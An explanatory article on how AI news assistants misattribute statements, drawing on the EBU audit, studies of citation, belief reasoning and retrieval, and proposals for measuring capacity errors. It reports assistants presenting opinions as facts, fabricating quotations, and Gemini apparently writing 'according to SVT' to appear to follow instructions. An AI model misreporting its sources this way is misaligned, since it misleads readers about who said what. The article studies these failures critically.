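When the BBC asked Perplexity why Zelensky doesn't wear suits, the answer quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that this person was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. The label may be literally true, but readers use the description of a speaker to decide how much weight to give an opinion, and many would want to know about the family connection.

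Answers can also leave out an outlet's political ties. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard collected 168 answers about US elections from seven chatbots in 2026. It found that 81 of them (48.2%) cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has ties to a political group. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who wrote in Politico that voters are "unknowingly being served partisan talking points" as neutral summaries.

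NewsGuard sells labels that tell chatbot users whether a news source is reliable, so it stands to gain from this result. The basic finding is still easy to check, because an answer either mentions a site's political ties or doesn't. The harm done by the omissions is less clear. A partisan site can report a candidate's age or voting record correctly, and the percentage doesn't show how many of the 81 answers repeated slanted claims.

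### Silence reported as a statement

The Georgian public broadcaster GPB also asked about Musk's salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website and concluded that, according to the site, Musk "did not use the Nazi salute". GPB had not reported whether he made the gesture, and its journalist pointed out that a source with no information on a subject can't confirm or deny anything about it.

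An assistant could reasonably have said that GPB had not covered this, if that was true. But the assistants were also often wrong about what a broadcaster had covered. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had no information about why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject. ChatGPT told ZDF that ZDF had nothing about the World Cup. Perplexity told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that NRK had no coverage of the Myanmar earthquake, then offered search results that included NRK pages.

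Together, these two errors could reverse what an outlet said. Suppose a newspaper reports that a minister took a bribe, the assistant's search misses the story, and the assistant reasons as Perplexity did about Musk. It would then tell the user that, according to the newspaper, the minister took no bribe. An assistant can avoid this by describing only its own search, as in "I found nothing about this on GPB's website," which is true even if the search was poor.

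### How far to trust the audit's figures

The instruction at the start of each question may have caused some of the false attributions. The broadcasters wanted to see how assistants treated their articles, so they asked for those articles by name. An assistant that has no suitable SVT article can still appear to comply by writing "according to SVT", and the EBU suggests that Gemini did this. People asking about the news don't normally add such an instruction, so they may see fewer false attributions. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the other three assistants received it too and rarely responded this way.

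The choice of raters probably made some errors easier to catch and others easier to miss. A journalist at SVT will immediately notice when an answer wrongly gives SVT an official opinion of Orbán, but is less likely to notice when an answer credits one ministry's claim to another. We can therefore learn more from the published examples about opinions wrongly attributed to news outlets than about officials' statements credited to the wrong source, though the second error may be just as common.

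The raters also had a stake in the outcome. The broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names kept raters from favouring one over another, but it couldn't keep them from judging all of them harshly. Project teams at each broadcaster checked that every significant problem had clear evidence behind it, which protects more against false alarms than against missed errors.

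Opinions seem to have been harder to judge than facts. Journalists answered "don't know" 123 times when asked whether an answer separated opinion from fact, but only 41 times when asked about its accuracy. The share of answers with significant opinion problems ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, so some variation is expected, but chance alone is very unlikely to turn a true rate of 6% into 17%. Either the assistants were much worse in some languages, or some newsrooms were much stricter. The EBU lists both as possible causes and warns against comparing countries.

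The BBC is the only broadcaster with results from two rounds. Significant problems with opinion and fact fell from 12% of 362 answers in the BBC's data in December 2024 to 3% of 237 answers about six months later. The drop is too large to be luck, and it happened even though the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants. Part of the drop may be because the organizers had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, which left out more of the fast-moving stories that assistants handle badly. The BBC's 3% is also half the average across all the broadcasters, so assistants may not have improved as much in other languages.

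### Tests of newer chatbots

The companies have since replaced many of the models. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the audit, but OpenAI had switched it to GPT-5 before the results came out in October 2025. The EBU (2025) said then that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published.

Other organizations have tested newer chatbots on the news, but they mostly measured different things. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* described a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", and nearly 36% of them contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three different faults, so it isn't directly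 comparable with the lower figures in the EBU audit. An answer that quoted everyone correctly could still fail because of the websites it chose.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately chatbots handle new facts. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions based on same-day stories from six regional BBC services. This is a good test of whether a chatbot can keep up with events, but not of whether it attributes statements correctly. A factual question has the same right answer whoever supplied it, so a chatbot could pass while crediting the BBC with every opinion the BBC reported.

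Two tests from August 2026 examined how AI systems handle falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. In such tests, an answer that said "Russian state media claim that ..." without adding whether the claim was true might count as a failure to debunk, even though it attributed the claim correctly.

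The improvement in the BBC's figures is encouraging, but the figures end in June 2025. Newer models are more capable in general and probably confuse Svyrydenko with Zelensky less often, though nobody has published ratings that would show how much they have improved.

### Finding the speaker in a novel

Researchers who study fiction have studied one part of the problem on its own: working out who spoke a given line. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) trained a small, specialized language model to do this and tested it on 22 English novels with more than 35,000 quotations. It named the right character 94.5% of the time.

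The system's accuracy depended on how the novelist introduced the speaker. It was right 99.3% of the time when a name accompanied the quotation, as in "Sarrasine cried", 95.5% when a pronoun or description did, as in "she said", and 89.3% when the narrator gave no indication, as in a long exchange of dialogue. Llama-3-8b, a small general-purpose model, scored 89.8% overall on the same novels.

Accuracy also depended on the amount of surrounding text. When Michel and colleagues lengthened the passages they gave their model from 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,000, its accuracy on "she said" quotations rose from 91.6% to 95.5%. This matters for retrieval systems because their short passages can separate "she said" from the sentence that identifies her.

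Attribution is harder in some ways in news answers. The researchers' model chose from a list of each novel's characters, and the scores cover only characters mentioned at least ten times, whereas a news story may mention an official only once. The model also had only one task, but a chatbot has to choose what to report, shorten it and combine it with other articles, and it can credit a claim to the wrong person or organization at any of these stages.

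The task also requires identifying only the person who voiced the words. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr Collins often passes on the opinions of his patron, Lady Catherine de Bourgh. A system that labels such a speech "Mr Collins" is scored as correct whether he is speaking for himself or for her. A report about a press officer and a minister would also need to make clear whether the press officer was speaking for the minister.

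### Naming an author from memory

Chatbots do far worse at attribution when they have no text to look at. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models thousands of quotations and asked who wrote them. The best models, among them GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, named the right author only about a quarter of the time, and several models were right less than 10% of the time. Many of the authors were fairly obscure, so the low scores partly reflect a hard test, but they are still a good reason not to ask a chatbot who said something unless it can search.

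The researchers then asked the models to summarize the context in which a quotation was written, without asking for a name. This is closer to how people ask for summaries. The models often left out the author, which Berman and colleagues call "suppression". They were interested in whose names the models left out, and don't claim that a summary must always name the author.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched authors of different races and genders by fame, estimated from the number of Google results for each name. GPT-5.1 gave no author for 47% of quotations from white men and 64% of those from Black women. When asked directly for the author, nine of the 11 models were right at least twice as often for white authors as for Latino or Asian ones. If news answers follow the same pattern, misattribution affects some people more than others, and a lesser-known official could lose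 credit for a remark more easily than a famous one.

The models did much better in another version of the test, where the prompt contained the quotation with its author's name, along with four similar quotations by other people. GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author in between 4% and 12% of cases, depending on the author's group. Llama-4 Maverick still failed for 15% of quotations from white men and 26% of those from Black women. The researchers had switched off most models' ability to reason before answering, so these models might do better in everyday use.

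These results fit the Zelensky example. A system that has the right article in its prompt usually, but not always, names the right person. The errors matter because a reader who sees a link to a real article has little reason to suspect that the name is wrong.

### Capacity errors remain uncounted

No study seems to have measured how often AI systems make capacity errors. The EBU audit comes closest, since a journalist who saw a personal remark reported as a ministry's position could have recorded it as a significant problem with opinion and fact. But the audit doesn't count such cases separately, and the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* gives no example of one. The tests on novels and famous quotations don't cover capacity errors.

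Wrong names are rare, but capacity errors may not be. A speaker's name normally appears right beside the remark, while the evidence for her capacity is often further away, so capacity errors are probably more common, though this is a guess.

These errors shouldn't be difficult to measure. Researchers could write pairs of news stories that are identical except for the speaker's role, and ask a chatbot to summarize each one. In one story, an official might say "Speaking for myself, the limit is too high", and in the other, "The agency has concluded that the limit is too high." If both summaries attribute the claim in the same way, at least one of them is wrong or leaves out the speaker's role. Researchers could also move the phrase that signals the role further from the remark, to see how far apart the two can be before the chatbot makes mistakes.

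Real documents would also work, as long as they state the speaker's capacity explicitly. A researcher could ask several chatbots about a hundred central bank staff papers that carry the usual disclaimer that the views expressed are not necessarily the bank's, and count how many answers begin with "The central bank estimates".

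## Claims reported as facts

Attribution loss makes an opinion look like a fact by leaving out the speaker. A verb can have the same effect even when the speaker is mentioned. In "she revealed that the limit is too high", where "she" is the harbour agency's deputy director, "revealed" presents her opinion as a fact.

### What each wording commits the writer to

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but nobody can sensibly say it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation that to assert something is to vouch for it. The speaker claims to believe that it is raining by asserting it, and then denies believing it.

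We can therefore test a report by adding "but I don't believe it" to a sentence, where "it" is the claim about the limit. If the result is absurd, the writer was vouching for that claim.

| Wording | With "but I don't believe it" added | Does the writer vouch for the claim about the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is too high | Absurd | Yes |
| She said that the limit is too high | Sensible | No |
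| She claimed that the limit is too high | Sensible | No, and the verb hints at doubt |
| According to her, the limit is too high | Sensible | No |
| She revealed that the limit is too high | Absurd | Yes |

Writers tend to choose "claimed" when they have doubts, though the word doesn't mean that the deputy director was wrong. If an AI system writes that the agency "said" the limit is safe and that its deputy director "claimed" it is too high, the system has taken the agency's side, even if neither the newspaper nor the podcast did.

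"Reveal" is a factive verb, as are "know", "realize" and "point out". A factive verb presupposes the claim that follows it, meaning that the sentence takes the claim for granted. You can recognize a presupposition because it remains when the sentence becomes a denial or a question. "She didn't reveal that the limit is too high" and "Did she reveal that the limit is too high?" both still treat the limit as too high, while "She didn't say that the limit is too high" leaves the matter open. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a false claim: "Did the Queen cheer because London is the capital of France?" You can't answer yes or no without seeming to accept that London is the capital of France.

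"Prove" and "confirm" present a claim as true only when they aren't negated. A writer who reports that "she confirmed that the limit is too high" endorses the claim, but one who reports that "she didn't confirm that the limit is too high" doesn't. This makes no difference in an ordinary summary, because most summaries report what people did say. A system that replaces "said" with "confirmed" for variety therefore adds an endorsement.

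The choice of verb can also suggest that a claim is false. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 language models, found that "thinks" nudges both people and models towards assuming that the person is mistaken. "The deputy director thinks" may therefore cast doubt on her claim, even though it sounds neutral. "Said" is usually the safest verb because it reports only that she made the claim.

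### When "she said" supports the writer's own claim

Even "said" isn't always neutral. Suppose a passenger asks why the ferry is late and a crew member replies, "The captain said there's fog." The crew member is offering the fog as the explanation, and "the captain said" only gives the source. Linguists call this use parenthetical because the words could move to the end like an aside, as in "There's fog, the captain said."

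A crew member who answers this way has to some extent vouched that there is fog. If there turns out to be none, "I only told you what he said" is a weak excuse. If the passenger had asked what the captain was complaining about, the crew member could have given the same five-word answer without vouching for the fog.

How far a writer is committed to a claim they report depends partly on the question they are answering. If a user asks, "What does the deputy director think of the speed limit?", "She said that it is too high" only reports her opinion. If the user asks, "Is the speed limit too high?", the same sentence reads as a yes, with her as the source. In the second case, an AI system that has also retrieved the agency's position should include it, or the reader will take one official's opinion as the answer.

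The meaning of "according to" also depends on the source. A writer who says that high water is at noon "according to the tide table" is normally vouching for the time, but one who writes "according to her, the limit is too high" is reporting the claim without endorsing it.

Language researchers built datasets to capture such differences well before today's chatbots. FactBank, from 2009, labels events in news stories by how certain each source is that they happened. For a sentence like "The official said that the ship sank," it would record that the official is certain and that the journalist hasn't committed herself. CommitmentBank, from 2019, covers claims inside denials, questions, conditionals and expressions of possibility. It records how committed the speaker is to the claim in each case, as Jhang (2026) explains in *Hearsay or Fact?*, a review of this work. The verb alone doesn't determine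 the speaker's commitment. "If she reveals that the limit is too high, shipping companies will sue" can be about a conclusion that she hasn't reached yet, even though "reveal" is a factive verb.

These datasets test whether a system can read a sentence and identify who is committed to which claims. A chatbot that summarizes a document needs a different skill, which is preserving those commitments as it writes.

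### Forty answers about TikTok

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three AI tools on research a journalist might do. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. In July and August 2025 they asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and cites them, questions about the collection.

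The researchers asked five questions. The broadest asked for the most dominant arguments for a ban, and the narrowest asked for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, point by point and with page numbers for the testimony. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. This produced 40 answers, which one researcher then checked sentence by sentence for statements that the documents didn't support.

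Twelve answers (30%) reported at least one claim as fact. The share was 40% for ChatGPT, 40% for Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The paper's results section lists 10 answers from Gemini and 15 from ChatGPT, but its method section reverses these numbers. If the researchers merely swapped the two counts, the percentages still hold, because 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 are both 40%.

Few of the errors were invented names or numbers, though several were fabricated quotations. More often the tools added confident descriptions of the documents, such as that an article was "written for a general audience", or left out who had made a claim. Hagar and colleagues call this omission "attribution drift". In one case, a tool presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as undisputed fact. In others, the tool asserted the concerns of somebody quoted in a news article as its own. Some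 answers hedged with phrases like "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way.

The 30% covers every kind of unsupported statement, and the researchers didn't count attribution drift separately, so it isn't a rate of attribution loss. It also rests on only 40 answers. If we treat them as a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%, and NotebookLM's better result could be luck. Hagar and colleagues describe the findings as directional.

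Having only one annotator matters more for attribution than it would for wrong dates. For example, an answer might list "TikTok gives China access to Americans' data" as a bullet point under the heading "Arguments for a ban." One careful reader might call this attribution loss, while another might think the heading makes clear whose view it is. With a second annotator, the researchers could have measured how often people disagree about such cases. In the EBU audit of news answers, journalists found significant problems with separating opinion from fact in 6% of answers. The audit used many more raters but a stricter threshold, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

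The study is most useful for the pattern it describes. A reader who checks the names and figures in such an answer will usually find them correct, and may therefore trust the rest.

Dropping the speaker can also hide a disagreement. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives an example from a drug recall. One news story reports that "the company said the impurity came from a third-party solvent supplier". Another reports that investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. A language model that summarized the stories wrote of "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier" and left out the investigators' finding. It also left out that the link was made by the company, which had an interest in blaming its supplier. If the summary had kept "the company said", a reader would at least have known to ask whether anyone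 disagreed.

### Summaries that believe everyone

AI tools also lose track of speakers in texts much shorter than the hundreds of pages used in the TikTok study. For *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had the language model Llama 3.3 70B summarize 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Two annotators checked each summary for ten types of error, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

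One of the ten errors is "viewpoint distortion", in which a summary presents what someone said in the conversation as fact. It appeared in 20.8% of the summaries. The researchers count crediting a remark to the wrong speaker as a separate error.

Viewpoint distortion tended to occur near the beginning of a summary. People often open a conversation by explaining why they need help, and the model would present that explanation as background fact. In one example, a person looking for something to watch rejects two television series, saying "I don't have that much time", and the summary states that the person did not have enough time.

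That example seems harmless, since people normally know how busy they are. In a less harmless example, an assistant writes that it is looking up a steak recipe online, and a summary reports that the assistant began looking one up. A chatbot can write that it is searching without doing so, and the summarizing model had no way to check. In a bank's records, the same mistake could turn "the agent said that he had cancelled the card" into "the agent cancelled the card". If he had not cancelled it, the customer might only find out from her next statement.

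Ramnath and colleagues accept that this error is subjective. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake, and note that an earlier set of ratings for conversation summaries didn't count it as an error. So 20.8% is the rate under a strict standard. Llama 3.3 is also an older model, and newer ones may do better.

The researchers then asked four language models to find the errors and scored them on a scale where guessing earns 50%. For viewpoint distortion in whole summaries, GPT-5 scored 78%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two open-weight models scored between 52% and 57%. Three of the four would have been little help to a developer who wanted a second model to check the first for attribution loss.

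### Whether models can tell a belief from a fact

The models may make these errors because they don't distinguish "she believes that X" from "X". KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about facts, knowledge and belief, tests this. In one of its 13 tasks, the user states a belief and asks about it: "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false. In another task, the belief is somebody else's, as in "Mary believes that X."

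In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), the first version of the study, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested 15 models. The models correctly confirmed 80.7% of the time that another person held a false belief, but only 54.4% of the time that the user held one. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use, ChatGPT correctly explains that the 10% figure is a myth but doesn't answer his question.

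The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and separates those released before May 2024 from newer ones.

| False beliefs correctly confirmed | Held by another person | Held by the user |
|---|---|---|
| 15 models in the 2024 preprint | 80.7% | 54.4% |
| Older models in the 2025 paper | 79% | 52.5% |
| Newer models in the 2025 paper | 95% | 62.6% |

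Dolan's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (2025) also gives the figures for newer models. The averages don't show how much the models differed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on users' true beliefs to 64.4% on their false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. For other people's beliefs, the newer models' accuracy was only 1.6% lower when the belief was false, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the paper.

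Despite the alarming headlines about this study, its result is fairly good for AI reports of other people's statements. The newer models were right 95% of the time about third parties, who are the subject of news summaries. The weakness with users' own beliefs matters when people ask for help with their own words. Someone who dictates notes for a speech, or asks for a summary of her own letter of complaint, wants to see what she said, but the model may correct it.

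Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, extended the first-person task to 18 phrases, including "I was told" and "I read online", and tested 10 open-weight models. With "I vaguely remember that X", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher when X was true than when it was false. The gap was 28 points with "I believe", while with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher when X was false.

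Nguyen and Salim suspected that the models were checking whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the answers mainly checked the fact. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, which raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48% to 81% for phrases like "I believe" and "I think". Requiring the models to check facts lowered it to 37%. The models could therefore do the task, and most of their failures came from confusing it with fact-checking.

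Nobody seems to have published KaBLE results for the leading closed models of 2026. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* provides the closest evidence, from a different test of who believes what. A model gets credit only if it answers every version of a question correctly. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, scored 12.3. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for humans. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the gap may already be smaller.

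### Which sources models believe

Attribution also affects which claim an AI system chooses when its sources disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organizations, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The two tables in each pair differed in a single detail, such as someone's nationality, and the model had to choose which was right. The researchers then added sources to the tables and measured how much the choice shifted.

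The sources were made-up government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. The models' answers tended to favour government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured a table with any source over one marked "No source available".

Du and colleagues found something similar with false statements about the real world. They told models thousands of falsehoods, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 different ways. Averaged over 16 models, versions like "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London" were more persuasive than chance would predict, and "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was less so.

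Neither study tested capacity errors, but together they suggest what effect one would have. If a website correctly reports the deputy director's podcast remark as her personal opinion, a retrieval system that finds this page alongside the agency's own would be comparing an individual with a government agency, and would probably favour the agency's position that the limit is safe. But if the website writes "The agency says that the limit is too high," both statements would seem to come from the agency, and the system would lose that reason for preferring the correct one. If it retrieved only a newspaper's report that the limit is safe, and not the agency's page, it might well favour the mistaken sentence.

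Omitting the attribution could also raise the remark's rank, though by less. If a newspaper's website leaves out "she said", the claim appears to come from the newspaper, which ranks above an individual as a source.

Repetition could make either error worse. When Schuster and colleagues showed models the same table twice from the same social media user, every model switched to favouring it over the government's table, though the second copy contained no new evidence. If several websites copy "The agency says that the limit is too high" from one careless AI answer, later systems may treat the copies as support for each other. The researchers reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by training it further, but telling models to ignore repetition mostly wasn't enough.

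These were small or older models choosing between two options without reasoning first, so a current chatbot might handle the harbour case better. Jhang reports results for models from late 2026 on a simpler question. For example, each model read that the ground was wet and people had umbrellas, and estimated how likely it was that it had rained. It then got one more piece of information, such as that there was a water festival nearby. In half the cases this began "Here is something else you learned", and in the other half "Someone said that".

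Information presented as something learned moved GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate by an average of 25 percentage points in the expected direction. Prefacing it with "Someone said that" reduced this shift by 5 points. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the shift was 22 points and the reduction was 3. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the shift was about 27 points and the reduction was about 4. An anonymous remark therefore kept roughly four-fifths or more of the weight of an established fact.

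This isn't necessarily a mistake. Jhang had no human estimates for comparison and doesn't say how large the discount should be. Most of us also believe a stranger who mentions a festival down the road. But the same discount would be too small for a disputed opinion, or for a company's explanation of its own contaminated drug. The experiment would be worth repeating with speakers who have a reason to lie.

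### Why the speaker disappears

The results of a similar test mostly count against the idea that models lose attributions because they don't understand the difference between reporting a claim and making it. Zheng and colleagues gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences like Moore's and asked whether they made sense. In one version, a speaker called Robin sincerely says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In another, a teacher has asked Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment, and the line is "The side gate is closed."

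Someone who reads a line aloud doesn't vouch for it, so the second version is fine, and most models treated it that way. With reasoning switched on, the worksheet raised their acceptance of the sentence by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence that was never odd. But the models seem to have done this by recalling a rule. Some of them named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues found that what each model would say in a given situation didn't match how it interpreted the same words from someone else. A model that recognizes a famous philosophical example may still miss the same distinction deep in a long court filing.

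The fact-checking explanation also has experimental support, since Nguyen and Salim could make a model's failures to confirm a user's false belief more or less common by changing one instruction. The same fact-checking habit could plausibly cause attribution loss. A model that checks "the limit is too high" against what it learned in training, and finds it believable, might omit "she said". If so, models should drop the speaker more often when the claim is true or widely accepted. Researchers could test this by inserting true and false claims into otherwise identical documents and comparing the summaries, but apparently nobody has.

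Compression is the most obvious explanation, since a summary has to leave things out and the speaker is easy to omit. Both studies fit this explanation, as Ramnath and colleagues asked for concise summaries and Hagar and colleagues asked for overviews of up to 300 documents. Neither study varied only the length of the answers, though that experiment would be inexpensive. If 400-word summaries keep attributions that 50-word summaries omit, users could get more of them by asking for longer answers.

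Compression can't be the only cause, though, because "revealed" is longer than "said", and several of the unsupported descriptions in the TikTok study made the answers longer. The style of the training text may also contribute. Encyclopedias, textbooks and how-to guides mostly state things outright, and a model that has learned to sound like them may state a senator's opinion as fact. This explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it properly would require training similar models on texts with more and fewer attributions, which is expensive.

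The last explanation is that developers reward confident prose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that tests which mark answers simply right or wrong encourage models to guess, because "I don't know" gets no marks. The paper is about uncertainty, so applying its argument to attribution is an extrapolation. Suppose a test asks what caused a contamination and the answer key contains only "a solvent supplier". Then "a solvent supplier" and "the company blames a solvent supplier" both get full marks, and training on such tests won't favor the second. If human raters prefer the shorter answer because it sounds more decisive, training on their ratings will discourage attribution. Nobody appears to have measured whether they do. A developer could find out by showing raters pairs of answers that differ only in whether they name the speaker.

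## Citing a document and naming the speaker

Many AI answers put a link after each claim. The link identifies the document, but one document can quote several people who disagree. If an AI system writes "The limit is too high" and links to the newspaper story about the harbour agency's deputy director, it has cited the right document without naming the person who made the claim.

### The "according to" test

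Hannah Rashkin and colleagues gave the standard definition of a supported sentence in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023). A sentence is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to this source, [sentence]." The reader must first be able to understand the sentence on its own, including what words like "it" refer to. The test measures faithfulness to the source rather than truth, so a sentence can pass even if the source is wrong.

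In the harbour case, the reader has to judge the sentence "According to this article, the limit is too high." A lenient reader will accept it, taking "according to" to cover claims that the article only passes on. A strict reader will object that the article only reports the deputy director's opinion. Both are following the instructions, so a sentence that leaves out the speaker can pass the test.

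Capacity errors should be easier to catch. "According to this article, the agency says that the limit is too high" is plainly wrong if the article includes the words "speaking for myself". But the people who apply the test may see only part of the article. In the human study in *Attributable by Construction*, annotators saw only the cited text and were told to disregard whatever the article might say elsewhere. That is a sensible way to measure how precise a citation is, but it means annotators can't see a disclaimer two paragraphs earlier.

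Suppose the newspaper mentions the disclaimer in one paragraph and quotes the remark in another. These are the verdicts I would expect from the definition, put as a table:

| Sentence in the AI answer | Judged against the whole article | Judged against one passage: "The limit is too high," the agency's deputy director said |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is too high | Passes with a lenient reader | Passes with a lenient reader |
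| The agency says that the limit is too high | Fails | May pass |
| The deputy director, speaking for herself, said that the limit is too high | Passes | Fails |

In the last row, the correct sentence fails unless the system also cites the paragraph with the disclaimer. A developer who trained a system to score well against single passages would teach it to leave disclaimers out.

### Where the speaker drops out

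A retrieval system splits documents into passages, fetches some of them, writes an answer and adds citations. No published test appears to have checked whether systems keep track of the capacity in which someone spoke through all these steps, so most of what follows is reasoning from how the systems work.

A central bank staff paper might have a notice on page 1 that the views are the authors' own and, on page 14, the sentence "We estimate that the tax raised prices by 3%."

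Splitting a long document separates a notice on page 1 from the text on page 14. The system in *Attributable by Construction*, for example, cuts long documents into 512-token passages, each repeating 64 tokens from the one before. If a page has about 650 tokens, page 14 begins roughly 19 passages after page 1. The overlap keeps a sentence intact when it straddles a cut, but it's too short to include a notice from 13 pages earlier.

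When a user asks how the tax affected prices, the software looks for passages about taxes and prices. It will probably miss the notice "The views expressed are those of the authors", which mentions neither. If the software keeps only the five best matches, a long paper about the tax can easily contain five better ones.

Fetching can also bring in facts about the wrong speaker. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tests this in the memory of AI assistants, which store facts from past conversations and fetch them later. The researchers put 13,435 facts from ten conversations into one store. In three of the conversations, a speaker had the same name as somebody in another conversation. For 54.3% of the questions about these people, the prompt contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering the facts by whom the person had been talking to reduced this to 30.1%, without making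 the system miss more relevant facts.

A stray fact in the prompt doesn't always end up in the answer. But it may well be harder to tell which capacity one person is speaking in than to tell apart two people with the same name. An official's personal and official remarks carry the same name and often concern the same subject, so a search has even less to separate them by.

At the writing step, the model has to work out who "we" are in a passage containing "We estimate". If the file's title includes the bank's name, "the central bank estimates" is a natural guess. *Attributable by Construction* gives some idea of how often such guesses are wrong. Its system rewrites each claim to make sense alone, replacing pronouns and restoring missing names, times and places. This step introduced an error in 12% of a sample of 300 claims, though the figure doesn't separate wrong speakers from wrong dates.

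Finally, the system correctly links to the staff paper, which contains the estimate. A link straight to page 14 would save readers time, but it would skip the only page where they could learn whose estimate it is.

### How a model decides to cite

Readers who see a citation after a claim normally assume that the model got the claim from that document. Three studies from 2026 tested this assumption, all on models much smaller than the leading chatbots.

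In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss studied the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. They asked each one twice, once with a document in the prompt that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda.") and once with an irrelevant document. They instructed the model to cite it only for information that came from the document.

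The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other, a piece at a time, and measured how this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. They scored each piece as

(P − I) / (R − I)

where R is the preference in the run with the relevant document, I is the preference in the run with the irrelevant one, and P is the preference after copying. When they copied values from the relevant run into the irrelevant one, a score of 1 meant that this piece alone had fully restored the citation.

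Changing the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore the citation or break it, even though the question is identical in both runs. The model seems to mark a name in the question as one that also occurs in the document, and later stages use that mark to determine whether to cite. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite may run alongside answering instead of following from it. Their best evidence is that when they amplified the parts of the model involved in citing by 20%, it added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed. The two processes are probably not completely separate, because in a harder test with several documents per question, a similar change also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. The researchers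 didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much the processes overlap.

If larger models cite in a similar way, a citation after a sentence about the harbour speed limit mostly shows that the cited document mentions the limit. That document could be the newspaper story, the agency's web page or a ferry captain's letter, regardless of whom the sentence credits.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often a model's claims come from memory when they should come from the fetched passages. They looked for a figure, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false figure must have used the passages, while one that repeats the original is relying on memory.

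| Model | Claims from memory | Of those, how many had a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 36 of 38 |
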